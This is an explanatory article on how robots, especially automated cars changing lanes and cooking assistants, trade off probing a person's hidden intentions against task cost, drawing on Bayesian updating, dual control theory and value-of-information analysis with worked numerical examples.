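# How robots weigh learning about a person against getting the task done

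## Acting around a person whose intentions are unknown

A robot that shares a road or a kitchen with people often has to act before it knows something about them that will determine how well the action turns out. Suppose an automated car must change lanes while a person is driving slightly behind it in the target lane. If that driver is willing to make room, the car can merge at once. Otherwise, merging risks a collision, and the car does better to slow down and merge behind the other vehicle. The car's sensors measure the other vehicle's position and speed, but not the driver's willingness to yield. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) states that a car can only infer drivers' intentions and aggressiveness indirectly.

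The car could commit to its best guess, or wait and watch. It could also edge toward the lane to see how the driver reacts, which would take a little time and make the ride slightly less comfortable. Research on this problem comes from control engineering, AI planning and human–robot interaction, and much of it concerns when learning about a person this way is worth the delay and discomfort.

A planner can fail by underestimating or overestimating how readily another driver will yield. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving*, point out that a planner which ignores other drivers' yielding reactions may never merge into dense traffic. In simulations reported in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), two comparison planners were overconfident that an uncooperative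 driver would yield, and collided. Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, found that in a simulated freeway lane change, a planner with perfect knowledge of every driver's internal state did significantly better than one that assumed all drivers were alike.

### Hidden states, beliefs and responses

A *hidden state*, written $\theta$, is a fact about the person that affects behaviour and the robot cannot observe, such as a goal, a driving style, or whether the driver is watching the road. In the simplest lane-change models $\theta$ has two values, which Zhu and colleagues code as −1 for a cautious driver and +1 for an aggressive one. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026) give yielding, aggressive merging and neutral cruising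 as examples of intents. They split each intent into modes, so a yielding driver may slow gradually or brake suddenly. In a kitchen $\theta$ might be the dish someone is making. People making the same omelette do the steps in different orders, so in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) attach a bank of possible ways of acting to each goal and average over it when they judge how well an observed action fits the goal.

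These models list the possible values of $\theta$ in advance. If a model has only two values and a driver fits neither, the robot still has to divide all its probability between them. The models also tend to hold $\theta$ fixed throughout an encounter, which is convenient and perhaps harmless over a few seconds. But a person's $\theta$ might change in response to the robot. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) simulate cars that nudge into drivers' lanes to test them, and they warn that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when probed.

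The robot's *belief*, $b(\theta)$, is its probability distribution over the possible hidden states. To revise the belief in the light of behaviour, the robot needs a *human response model*

$$P(h \mid x, a, \theta),$$

the assumed probability of each human action $h$, given the physical situation $x$, the robot's own action $a$ and the hidden state. The $a$ is essential. Without it the person is a moving obstacle, whose path the robot can predict but whose reactions it cannot provoke.

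The response model in Zhu and colleagues is simple enough to state. A driver with no automated car close ahead cruises at a preferred speed. Once the automated car is within a set distance ahead, and near the driver's lane but still outside it, the driver aims for the speed

$$v_{\text{target}} = v_{\text{car}} + \theta\,\Delta v,$$

where $\Delta v$ is a fixed positive amount. A cautious driver therefore drops below the car's speed and opens a gap, while an aggressive driver speeds up and closes it. Random variation in the driver's acceleration blurs the difference. After the car has entered the lane, both kinds of driver follow it at the same desired gap, and $\theta$ drops out of the equation. So the hidden state shows itself only while the car is close ahead and not yet in the lane. (Whether real drivers behave like this, and where the numbers in such a model come from, is a separate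 difficulty.)

### One lane change in numbers

A single lane change with fixed numbers lets us compare planning methods on the same decision. The driver yields with probability 0.6. Penalties are in arbitrary units that combine delay, discomfort and danger.

| Action | Cost | Chance that a yielding driver brakes | Chance that a non-yielding driver brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preliminary actions* | | | |
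| Hold position for one step | 0.3 | same for both drivers | same for both drivers |
| Nudge toward the lane | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Hard cut-in | 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| *Final decisions* | | | |
| Merge | 0 if the driver yields, 20 if not | – | – |
| Drop behind | 4 | – | – |

The car may merge or drop behind straight away. Otherwise, unless stated differently, it takes one preliminary action, sees whether the driver brakes, and then makes one final decision, and the costs of both are added together. A preliminary action does not change the cost of merging or dropping behind. The hard cut-in is a sharp move toward the lane from which the car can still back out. A non-yielding driver who happens to brake after a nudge is still non-yielding, so merging in front of that driver still has a cost of 20.

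Suppose the car nudges. *Bayes' rule* gives the new belief $b'$ after a reaction $h$:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{P(h \mid x, a, \theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(h \mid x, a, \theta')\, b(\theta')}.$$

The robot multiplies the old probability of each hidden state by the chance that a person in that state would have reacted this way, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The probability that the driver yields and brakes is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the probability that the driver does not yield but still brakes is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The total probability of braking is 0.58, so after the car sees the driver brake, the probability it assigns to the driver yielding rises to 0.54 / 0.58, or about 0.93. If the driver does not brake, the products are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for yielding and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for not yielding, so the probability of yielding falls to 0.06 / 0.42, or about 0.14.

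In terms of odds, the car starts at 1.5 to 1 that the driver yields. A yielding driver is nine times as likely as a non-yielding one to brake after a nudge, so braking multiplies the odds by nine, to 13.5 to 1, and no braking divides them by nine. The size of the update depends only on the ratio between the two drivers' probabilities of reacting that way. If both kinds of driver braked 90% of the time, the car would learn nothing from the nudge, even though the driver would usually brake.

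To compare actions before taking them, a planner needs a measure of how uncertain a belief is. The usual choice is *entropy*,

$$H(b) = -\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log_2 b(\theta),$$

in bits. It is 0 when the robot is certain and 1 when two possibilities are equally likely. Thirty equally likely recipes come to 4.9 bits. The car's starting belief of 0.60 has an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum for a two-way question. After braking, 0.36 bits remain, and after no braking 0.59.

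The car cannot know in advance which reaction it will get, so it averages. The *information gain* of an action is the expected fall in entropy once the person has reacted:

$$IG(a) = H(b) - \sum_h P(h \mid x, a)\, H(b'_h),$$

where $b'_h$ is the belief after reaction $h$, and $P(h \mid x, a)$ is the chance of that reaction under the current belief. For the nudge, the expected remaining entropy is 0.58 × 0.36 + 0.42 × 0.59, about 0.46 bits, and the information gain is 0.97 − 0.46, about 0.51 bits. Holding position gains nothing, since both kinds of driver respond to it alike. The car has then paid 0.3 and still believes 0.60.

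A single reaction can leave a robot less sure than before, although the expected entropy cannot rise if the response model is right. If the car had started with a belief of 0.9 and then seen no braking, the update would have lowered its belief to exactly 0.5 and raised its entropy from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. In this case, it is useful for the car to discover that uncertainty before merging.

### Watching, probing and asking

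A robot can keep its estimate of a person's goal up to date by watching them. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018), a robot predicted its partner's next goal from the partner's ongoing motion and re-planned its own actions in real time. Participants preferred it to a robot that did not adapt to them. When people reveal their goals in the ordinary course of a task, there may be little reason for the robot to do more than watch.

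Watching is a poor way for a robot car to learn a driver's intentions before a lane change. Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018), in *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a robot car trying to move into a lane where a person is driving. If the car waits, both conservative and aggressive drivers keep a steady speed, so it can't tell which kind of driver it faces, however long it waits. If it starts to move over, a conservative driver slows down and an aggressive one may accelerate. The problem is milder in cooking. Ghose and colleagues note that pancakes and muffins both begin with mixing batter, so an observer who sees only that step can't tell which the person is making.

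A *probe* is a robot action chosen at least partly because the person's reaction to it will be informative. A car that edges over only to change lanes also learns from the other driver's reaction, but the move is not a probe because the car's planner did not factor in that information when choosing it. The two kinds of move may look identical from outside. Human drivers' movements can be ambiguous in the same way. Ehrhardt (2025), in *Please let me merge*, a dissertation on motorway slip roads, classes a vehicle's motion as implicit communication because what it communicates is inseparable from the manoeuvre and need not be intentional.

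Safety also limits how a robot can probe a person. Chen and colleagues note that if the robot car switches lanes when the two vehicles are very close, the driver has no time to react, and participants in their driving simulator said they felt unsafe. The running example represents these problems with a fixed penalty of 0.4 for the nudge, but on a real road the penalty would depend heavily on the gap between the cars.

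A robot cannot always learn a person's intentions by asking. On a motorway, it has hardly any way to ask. According to Ehrhardt, eye contact and gestures help to settle conflicts in slower city traffic, while the motion of the vehicles plays the major role on fast slip roads. In a kitchen the robot can speak, but the 2026 paper by Ghose and colleagues gives reasons why speech may not be enough. Someone who asks for oatmeal has not said whether to use milk or water, which toppings to prepare, or in what order to work, so either the robot must ask a string of follow-up questions or the person must describe every step. A question may also interrupt another conversation, and some people have disabilities that make it hard to state their intentions directly.

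A question can be modeled in the same way as a nudge: $a$ is the question, $h$ is the answer, and the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule. A question takes up the person's attention but barely changes the physical situation, whereas a nudge also moves the car. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), a cooking robot asks a question whenever the entropy of its belief over goals exceeds an interruption cost. That cost is highest right after a question and then falls linearly to a minimum, which discourages repeated interruptions. In *PACT* (2026), each clarifying question instead uses up part of a limited budget.

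The rule in the 2025 cooking paper has two oddities. First, it compares the interruption cost with the robot's present uncertainty rather than with how much the best available question would reduce it, so the robot could in principle interrupt someone to ask a question whose answer tells it very little. Second, when choosing a question, it treats every possible answer as equally likely. This hardly matters when the robot's belief is nearly even. But if the robot is already 90% sure and the answers are as reliable as the reactions to the nudge, equal weights would give an apparent loss of 0.08 bits of information, while the correct weights give a gain of 0.21 bits.

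### Planning several steps ahead

The lane change in the table is over after two moves at most. Real encounters last longer, and a planner cannot work through every way in which they might continue. The common remedy is *receding-horizon planning*, which engineers call model predictive control. At each step the robot looks for the actions that minimise expected cost over the next $N$ steps,

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c(x_k, a_k, h_k)\right],$$

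where $c$ is the cost of a step, and the expectation runs over the hidden state, according to the current belief, and over the person's reactions, according to the response model. The robot executes only $a_0$. It then observes what the person does, updates the belief, moves the horizon forward by one step and plans again.

In one ramp merge simulated by Zhu and colleagues, the car plans 15 steps of 0.1 seconds each, or 1.5 seconds ahead, so no single plan covers the whole merge. The car starts with no information about whether the other driver is cautious or aggressive. At 0.8 seconds it accelerates to prompt a reaction, though this means tracking its preferred speed less closely in the short term. The other driver yields, the car's estimate settles on cautious, and by 5.2 seconds the car is merging ahead of the other driver without having to brake.

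A plan can make use of a revealing reaction only if its later actions can depend on that reaction. If the planner fixes every action in advance, the reaction cannot change the plan, so there is no reason to sacrifice task performance to get it. In the running example, the final decision can vary because the car makes it after seeing whether the driver braked.

The nudge carries a penalty of 0.4 and removes about half a bit of uncertainty on average. These are in different units, and the information gain alone does not convert one into the other. The nudge is worthwhile if seeing the driver's reaction before choosing between merging and dropping behind lowers the expected penalty from that choice by more than 0.4.

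## The dual effect in control theory

Control engineers faced a version of this problem before robots had to merge into traffic. A controller may have to steer a machine or a chemical process whose behaviour is known only roughly, and every input it applies also gives information about that behaviour. *Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) introduced dual control and posed the problem of designing a controller that handles both steering and learning optimally. *Dual control theory. IV* (Feldbaum, 1961) derived a general algorithm for the optimal strategy.

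Feldbaum used *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the last step. At each step it picks the input that minimises the immediate cost plus the expected cost of all later steps. The calculation includes the controller's uncertainty, so it accounts for how an input can lower later costs by giving the controller better information. Tse (1974) points out in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods* that in most situations nobody can compute the answer, because the controller would need a stored decision for every possible state of knowledge.

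Tse also separates two kinds of control law that engineers had tended to confuse. A *feedback* law uses the measurements made so far but ignores future ones, so whatever it learns is "accidental". A *closed-loop* law also uses what the controller knows about future measurements, such as how noisy they will be, and can therefore plan its own learning. The passive planners in this field are feedback laws in Tse's sense. *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1974) states that a closed-loop policy can adapt actively only when the control has a *dual effect*, meaning that it changes the controller's uncertainty about the state as well as the state itself.

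### The definition

The formal definition compares a controller's inputs with doing nothing. Let $z_k$ be the hidden quantity at step $k$, $I_k$ everything the controller has observed and done by then, and $\hat z_k = \mathbb{E}[z_k \mid I_k]$ its estimate. The *central moment* of order $r$ is

$$M_k^r = \mathbb{E}\left[(z_k - \hat z_k)^r \mid I_k\right].$$

For $r = 2$ this is the variance. Higher orders describe the shape of the distribution, such as how lopsided it is or how heavy its tails are. In the restatement by Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, the control has *no dual effect of order* $r$ if

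$$\mathbb{E}\left[M_k^r \mid y^j, u^{k-1}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[M_k^r \mid y_0^j, u^{k-1} = 0\right]$$

for every sequence of inputs $u^{k-1}$ up to step $k-1$ and every $j \le k$. Here $y^j$ stands for the measurements up to step $j$, and $y_0^j$ for the measurements that the same random disturbances would have produced with all inputs at zero. The control has a dual effect if the equality fails for some $r \ge 2$. The definition starts at two because the first central moment is always zero. A control that moves the system will usually move the estimate too, but this does not count. Only a change in the spread or shape of the remaining uncertainty does.

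A system without a dual effect is *neutral*, a term that *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty* (2023) traces to Feldbaum.

Central moments require numerical values, and categories such as "omelette" and "pancakes" have no average. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, therefore use entropy for categorical hidden states. By their definition, a control input has a dual effect if it can affect, with nonzero probability, either the entropy of a categorical hidden state or a central moment of order two or higher. In the lane change, the nudge has a dual effect because it changes the entropy of the car's belief, while holding position does not.

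### Why known linear systems are neutral

Many standard control problems have no dual effect at all. Take a system

$$x' = x + bu + w,$$

where $x$ is the current state, $u$ the input, $x'$ the next state and $w$ Gaussian noise with variance 1. The *gain* $b$, which sets how strongly the input acts, is known. The controller doesn't see the state directly but has a sensor that reports $x'$ with Gaussian error, also of variance 1.

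Before the sensor reports, the controller predicts $\hat x + bu$. The true next state minus this prediction is $(x - \hat x) + w$. The term $bu$ appears in both and cancels, so the input has no influence on how wrong the prediction is. If the variance of the controller's estimate was $P$, the prediction has variance $P + 1$, and the sensor reading brings it down to

$$P' = \frac{P+1}{P+2}.$$

Starting from $P = 1$, the result is 0.67 whether the input is 0, −1 or −100. A Gaussian distribution's variance determines all its higher central moments, so the input cannot change those either.

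The same cancellation happens in larger linear systems with known parameters and Gaussian noise. Engineers usually study these systems with a quadratic cost, and call the combination LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian). The systems are neutral even without the quadratic cost, but that cost makes the optimal controller very simple. The controller estimates the state and then acts exactly as it would if the estimate were true, which is called *certainty equivalence*. *Separation* is a weaker property, in which the controller still uses its past observations only to estimate the state, but may apply a different formula to the estimate than it would to the known state.

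Bar-Shalom and Tse stated a theorem in 1974 for systems with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and any kind of sensor. In these systems, certainty equivalence is optimal for all choices of the cost weights if and only if the control has no dual effect of second order. For almost fifty years, this seemed to settle fully when a controller can ignore learning.

Derpich and Yüksel found that half of this claim is false, because a system can have a dual effect even when a controller loses nothing by ignoring it. In their counterexample, the sensor reports nothing at the first step and only the sign of the state at the second. The first input shifts the state, which changes how much the controller can learn from the sign. If the input makes the state large and positive, the controller can predict the sign and learns almost nothing from it. The sign is most informative when positive and negative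 are equally likely, which happens when the first input is zero. Zero is also the certainty-equivalent input, so a controller that ignores the dual effect still chooses the optimal first input.

Derpich and Yüksel also object that the 1974 definition covers every conceivable input, including absurd ones. In another of their examples, the sensor is exact while the state stays within a certain range and noisy beyond it. The best controller always keeps the state within that range, so the noise never affects it. The control still has a dual effect under the 1974 definition, because an extreme input could drive the state out of the range. Derpich and Yüksel propose comparing only policies in a set that includes the optimal one and the certainty-equivalent one. They prove that a weaker condition, having no dual effect within that set, is enough for certainty equivalence to be optimal. This seems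 relevant to driving, where some manoeuvres would be very informative but no acceptable planner would choose them.

### An unknown gain

The cancellation fails once the controller does not know $b$. Suppose now that it observes $x$ exactly and wants the next state to be close to zero, with cost $x'^2$. It believes that $b$ is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $P$. The expected cost of an input is then

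$$\mathbb{E}[x'^2] = (x + mu)^2 + Pu^2 + 1.$$

The first term is what the cost would be if the gain were exactly $m$ and there were no noise. The second is the penalty for applying an input whose effect is uncertain, and it grows with the square of the input. The 1 comes from the noise.

A certainty-equivalent controller treats $m$ as the true gain and chooses $u = -x/m$. Minimising the full expression gives a smaller input,

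$$u = -\frac{mx}{m^2 + P}.$$

*Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) gives a more general form of this formula for the last step of a control problem, when no later decision could benefit from learning. *Caution* means holding back because the effect of an input is uncertain.

After acting, the controller sees $x' - x = bu + w$. This is a measurement of $b$, and a larger input makes $b$ stand out more from the noise. The variance of the gain falls to

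$$P' = \frac{P}{1 + Pu^2},$$

an update that Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, use for the same kind of unknown gain. With $x = 1$ and $P = 1$, the numbers are as follows.

| Mean gain | Controller | Input | Expected cost | Gain variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No input | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | Certainty-equivalent | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
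| 1 | Cautious | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | No input | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | Certainty-equivalent | −10 | 101 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | Cautious | −0.10 | 1.99 | 0.99 |

With a mean gain of 1, the certainty-equivalent controller performs no better than one that applies no input. The cautious controller performs better but learns less, because it applies a smaller input. Neither controller is *probing*, since neither takes future learning into account when choosing its input.

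When the mean gain is 0.1, the cautious controller nearly stops acting. The sign of the gain is uncertain, so a large input might make matters worse. But an input of −0.10 reveals almost nothing about the gain, so at the next step the estimate is about as uncertain as before and the input is small again. *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (Wittenmark, 1971) is an early report on this *turn-off* problem. If the true gain is 2, the state would be easy to control, but the controller may take a long time to learn that.

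In this system the random noise eventually helps the controller learn, but only after pushing the state far from its target. If the noise carries the state to 10, the cautious input grows to −0.99 and the gain variance falls from 1 to about 0.5 in one step. A gain that changes over time makes the problem worse. Near $x = 1$ the cautious input removes only about 0.01 from the variance at each step, so if drift in the gain adds more than that, the variance grows as the controller runs. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), a set of lecture slides from DTU Compute at the Technical University of Denmark, recommends cautious control for constant or nearly constant parameters and calls it unsuitable for time-varying systems in general.

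Bar-Shalom and Tse's 1976 paper contains a simulation that shows what a deliberate probe can achieve here. The system runs for two steps,

$$x' = 0.7x + bu + 3.5 + w,$$

from a starting state of 0, with noise variance 0.2. The cost is half the sum of the squared states and of 0.2 times the squared inputs. In one case the gain has mean 0 and variance 0.5. Four control methods, one of them certainty-equivalent, chose a first input of zero, for an average cost of 24.10. Bar-Shalom and Tse searched for the best first input by running 10,000 random trials for each candidate, and found 1.67, with a cost of 17.60. Their own approximate method chose 2.40 and cost 18.70.

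On average, the input of 1.67 does not help at the first step, because the gain is as likely to be negative as positive, and it adds roughly 1 to that step's expected cost. But it reduces the variance of the gain from 0.5 to about 0.06, so the controller can push in the right direction at the second step. An input of −1.67 would have worked equally well, because the amount the controller learns depends only on the size of the push.

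The paper's other six cases give weaker support for probing. In those, certainty equivalence led to a cost 5% to 37% higher than the best first input did. A simpler method, which plans as though it will make no further measurements and then re-plans when one arrives, came within 5% of the best in every case. This method accounts for uncertainty but gives no weight to learning. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute its success partly to the short horizon and partly to accidental learning, since even a controller that wasn't trying to learn the gain applied an input large enough to reveal something about it. Two-step problems can't show how much probing would help over longer horizons. Still, a planner may lose far more by ignoring its uncertainty than by not deliberately reducing it.

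### People as the unknown system

A driver's willingness to yield resembles an unknown gain with mean near zero, because the car doesn't know whether the driver will slow down or speed up if it moves toward the lane. A very cautious car stays where it is, which gives the driver nothing to respond to, so the car doesn't find out. It may then wait indefinitely beside a driver who would have let it in, much like the controller that turned itself off. The comparison is loose, since a driver's response is not linear and a collision is not a quadratic cost.

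Not every model of a person gives the robot this kind of influence. Suppose the response does not depend on the robot's action, so that

$$P(h \mid x, a, \theta) = P(h \mid x, \theta).$$

The action $a$ then drops out of Bayes' rule, so in a given situation the robot's action doesn't change what it learns from the person's next move. Hu and Fisac model, among other behaviours, an "oblivious" person who ignores everyone else on the road. If the robot knew the person was oblivious, it would learn nothing directly from a nudge. If it is unsure whether the person is oblivious or responsive, a nudge may help it find out, because only a responsive person's behaviour depends on the nudge.

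Even with an oblivious person, the robot's action can change which situation comes next, and some situations reveal more about the person than others. If a cook is mixing batter, a robot that fetches the remaining ingredients does not affect whether the cook wants pancakes or muffins, but it lets the cook reach sooner for a frying pan or a muffin tin. The robot can also change how well it sees. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) notes that a dual effect arises whenever the control can affect the estimation variance, including through sensor noise that depends on the state. A robot that moves to where it can see a person's face would be an example.

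The timing of measurements can create the same link. Ramesh, Sandberg and colleagues, in *On the Dual Effect in State-Based Scheduling of Networked Control Systems*, study sensors that transmit only when the state meets some criterion. The controller's inputs affect the state, and therefore whether a measurement arrives. Similarly, if a kitchen partner spoke up only when the robot got in the way, the robot's actions would affect what it learned.

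A person can also react to the robot without giving it any dual effect. Suppose a driver's next speed is

$$v' = v + k(\theta - v) + ca + w,$$

where $\theta$ is the driver's preferred speed and the robot knows $k$ and $c$. The driver plainly responds to the robot, but the robot can subtract $ca$ exactly, as the controller with a known gain could subtract $bu$. What remains is equally informative about $\theta$ for every action. For a direct dual effect, the action has to change how strongly the hidden state shows in the person's behaviour.

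In the yielding model from Zhu and colleagues' 2026 paper, only some of the car's actions have a dual effect. Moving into the zone close ahead of the driver has one, because cautious and aggressive drivers behave differently there. Once the car is in the zone, changing its speed shifts the target speeds of both kinds of driver by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at $2\Delta v$. Speeding up or slowing down within the zone therefore gives the car no extra information about the driver, unless the driver reaches an acceleration limit.

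### Having a dual effect and using it

The definition concerns how an input can affect uncertainty. It doesn't depend on why a planner chose the input, whether the uncertainty rose or fell, or whether the change was useful. In the table above, the certainty-equivalent input of −10 has by far the largest effect on the gain variance, but the controller that chose it doesn't take learning into account, and the input's expected cost is 101.

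This matters when a paper presents the dual effect as a merit of its method. Hu and Fisac follow Mesbah (2018) in dividing dual control methods into explicit and implicit ones, and they prove that the policy of their implicit planner "has dual control effect". In the proof, they note that the robot's control enters the formulas for updating the belief about the person, and so can change that belief's covariance or entropy. But all the planners in their simulations use the same inference scheme, including three baselines that Hu and Fisac describe as having no dual control effect. When one of these baselines moves the car and the person reacts, its control enters the same belief update, so by the letter of the definition the baselines have a dual effect too.

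The definition requires only that the control can change the covariance, so the proof doesn't depend on the robot becoming more certain about the person. As printed, the covariance formula adds a positive term to the old covariance, which would make the robot less certain after every observation. This is presumably a misprint, since the standard Gaussian update adds the inverses of the covariances, but the theorem would hold with either formula.

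When Hu and Fisac's planner compares possible actions, it predicts how the person's reactions would change its belief and lets its later actions depend on the result. Their baseline, a non-dual scenario tree, leaves the effect of future observations on the belief out of its plans. Tse described this difference in 1974 as the one between closed-loop and feedback laws. The difference lies in the planner, while the dual effect is a property of the robot, the person and the sensors together. A planner can probe only if the dual effect is present, but it may never use it. Evidence that a planner probes well therefore has to come from its performance, preferably compared with that of a planner that is identical except that it doesn't anticipate what it will learn.

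Even a planner that anticipates learning correctly may have no reason to probe. Wang and colleagues study when learning leaves the expected future cost unchanged. In one of their examples, the future cost depends only on how far the variance exceeds a threshold. Once the variance is below the threshold, further inputs can still reduce it, but this does not lower the cost. They also prove, for sufficiently smooth cost functions in their one-dimensional model, that learning makes no difference exactly when the future cost is the expected value of some fixed function of the hidden quantity. In that case the true value of the hidden quantity determines the cost, and the controller cannot lower it by knowing more.

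The same can be true of the lane change. Suppose a lorry pulls into the space ahead, so the car must drop behind, at a cost of 4, whatever the other driver is like. A nudge would still have a dual effect and yield half a bit of information, but it would add 0.4 to the cost with no benefit.

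## What information about a person is worth

Finding out whether a driver will yield helps a self-driving car only if the answer could change what the car does next. Decision analysts measure the value of that information in the same units as the costs of the decision. "Information Value Theory" (Howard, 1966) is a classic account of the method, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984).

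Howard was reacting to attempts to use Claude Shannon's information theory, the source of the entropy measure, outside communications engineering. Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities. If someone is as likely to lose everything on the stock market as to have whale steak for supper, news of either event carries the same amount of information, even though their consequences are very different.

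### Perfect and imperfect information

Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an uncertain quantity before the decision. The most that a decision-maker should pay for this is the *value of perfect information*. In terms of costs, it is

$$V_{\text{perfect}} = \min_d \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,C(d,\theta) \;-\; \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\min_d C(d,\theta),$$

where $d$ is the final decision and $C(d,\theta)$ its cost when the hidden state is $\theta$. The term before the minus sign is the expected cost of the best single decision under the present belief. The term after it is the expected cost when the decision can differ from one hidden state to another.

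In the lane change, merging at once has an expected cost of 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the car's best immediate decision is to drop behind, at a cost of 4. A car that knew what the driver would do would merge in front of a yielding driver at no cost and drop behind otherwise, for an average cost of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Perfect information is therefore worth 4 − 1.6 = 2.4.

A driver's reaction is weaker evidence than a clairvoyant's answer. The value of seeing the reaction to an action $a$ is

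$$V(a) = \min_d \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,C(d,\theta) \;-\; \sum_h P(h \mid x,a)\,\min_d \sum_\theta b'_h(\theta)\,C(d,\theta).$$

The car now chooses the best decision for each reaction, using the updated belief $b'_h$. If the driver brakes after a nudge, there is still a 7% chance that the driver will not yield, so merging has an expected cost of 1.38. The car merges because dropping behind would cost 4. If the driver does not brake, the car drops behind. The expected cost over both reactions is 0.58 × 1.38 + 0.42 × 4 = 2.48, so observing the reaction is worth 4 − 2.48 = 1.52. Adding the nudge's own cost of 0.4 brings the total to 2.88.

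| Preliminary action | Information gain (bits) | Expected cost of final decision | Value | Price | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Hold position | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| Nudge | 0.51 | 2.48 | 1.52 | 0.4 | 2.88 |
| Hard cut-in | 0.89 | 1.69 | 2.31 | 1.5 | 3.19 |

The hard cut-in removes nearly all the uncertainty, but it is a worse choice than the nudge because the car gains 0.79 from the extra 0.38 bits and loses 1.1 to get them.

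No observation of a quantity can be worth more than perfect information about it. Howard compares this limit to the Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine that engineers use as a benchmark for real ones. In the lane change, a planner could therefore reject any probe that sets the task back by more than 2.4, without working out how drivers would react to it.

Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company's cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Without further information, the company should bid 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost in advance would add only 1/96. Learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, although that bid is only twice as spread out as the cost. Knowing the rival bid is worth more because it lets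 the company control whether it wins the contract.

Learning both quantities would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. So a planner can't always value two observations separately and add the results.

### How value differs from information gain

Suppose the penalty for dropping behind were 1 instead of 4. Merging would then make sense only if the driver were more than 95% likely to yield. Braking after a nudge raises that probability to only 93%, so the car would drop behind whether or not the driver braked. The nudge would therefore be worth nothing, even though it would still provide 0.51 bits of information.

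| Cost of dropping behind | Best cost without a probe | Information gain from nudge (bits) | Value of nudge | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.51 | 1.52 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.51 | 3.84 | 4.8 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |

The nudge is most valuable when dropping behind has a cost of 8, because merging then has the same expected cost. The nudge itself has a cost of 0.4, and its value exceeds that when the cost of dropping behind is between about 2.1 and 16.2. Information gain stays the same as the cost of dropping behind changes, because its formula does not include the cost of the final decision.

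Two nudges can be worth something together even when a single nudge is worth nothing. Suppose dropping behind carries a penalty of 1 and a driver's two reactions are independent given the driver's type. If the driver brakes both times, the probability of yielding rises above 99% and the car merges. The pair of nudges is worth 0.41. At a penalty of 0.4 each, their total penalty of 0.8 would still exceed that value, but a planner that valued each nudge separately would put their combined worth at zero.

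Ranking observations by information gain can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose that dropping behind again carries a penalty of 1, and that 30% of yielding drivers flash their headlights while non-yielding drivers never do. Watching for a flash provides only 0.15 bits on average, less than a third of what the nudge provides. But a flash shows for certain that the driver will yield, so the car can merge safely 18% of the time and avoid the penalty each time it does. Watching for a flash is therefore worth 0.18, while the nudge is worth nothing.

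This reversal cannot happen between the nudge and the hard cut-in. If someone randomly misreported about 9% of drivers' reactions to the cut-in, the reports would be exactly as reliable as reactions to the nudge. A planner that saw the accurate reactions could add such errors itself, so the reaction to the cut-in is worth at least as much in every decision, ignoring the drawbacks of the maneuvers themselves. The headlight flash and the nudge are not related in this way, and which is worth more depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

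A kitchen robot may judge it equally likely that the cook is making pancakes or muffins. If its next job is to fetch flour, which both require, asking the cook has no immediate value, though the 2025 cooking robot described earlier might still ask simply because it was uncertain. The answer becomes valuable once the robot has to choose between a frying pan and a muffin tin.

### Why free information cannot hurt

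None of the values above is negative. Under certain premises, free information never has negative expected utility for an agent that updates correctly. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits the statisticians L. J. Savage (1954) and I. J. Good (1967) with each showing this.

Let $C(d \mid h)$ be the expected cost of decision $d$ after reaction $h$. A car that decides without looking must choose the same $d$ whatever the driver would have done. A car that looks can choose a different $d$ for each reaction. The result says that

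$$\sum_h P(h)\,\min_d C(d \mid h) \;\le\; \min_d \sum_h P(h)\,C(d \mid h).$$

The left side cannot be larger, because a car that sees the reaction can still make the decision it would have made without seeing it. The two sides are equal when the same decision is best after every reaction.

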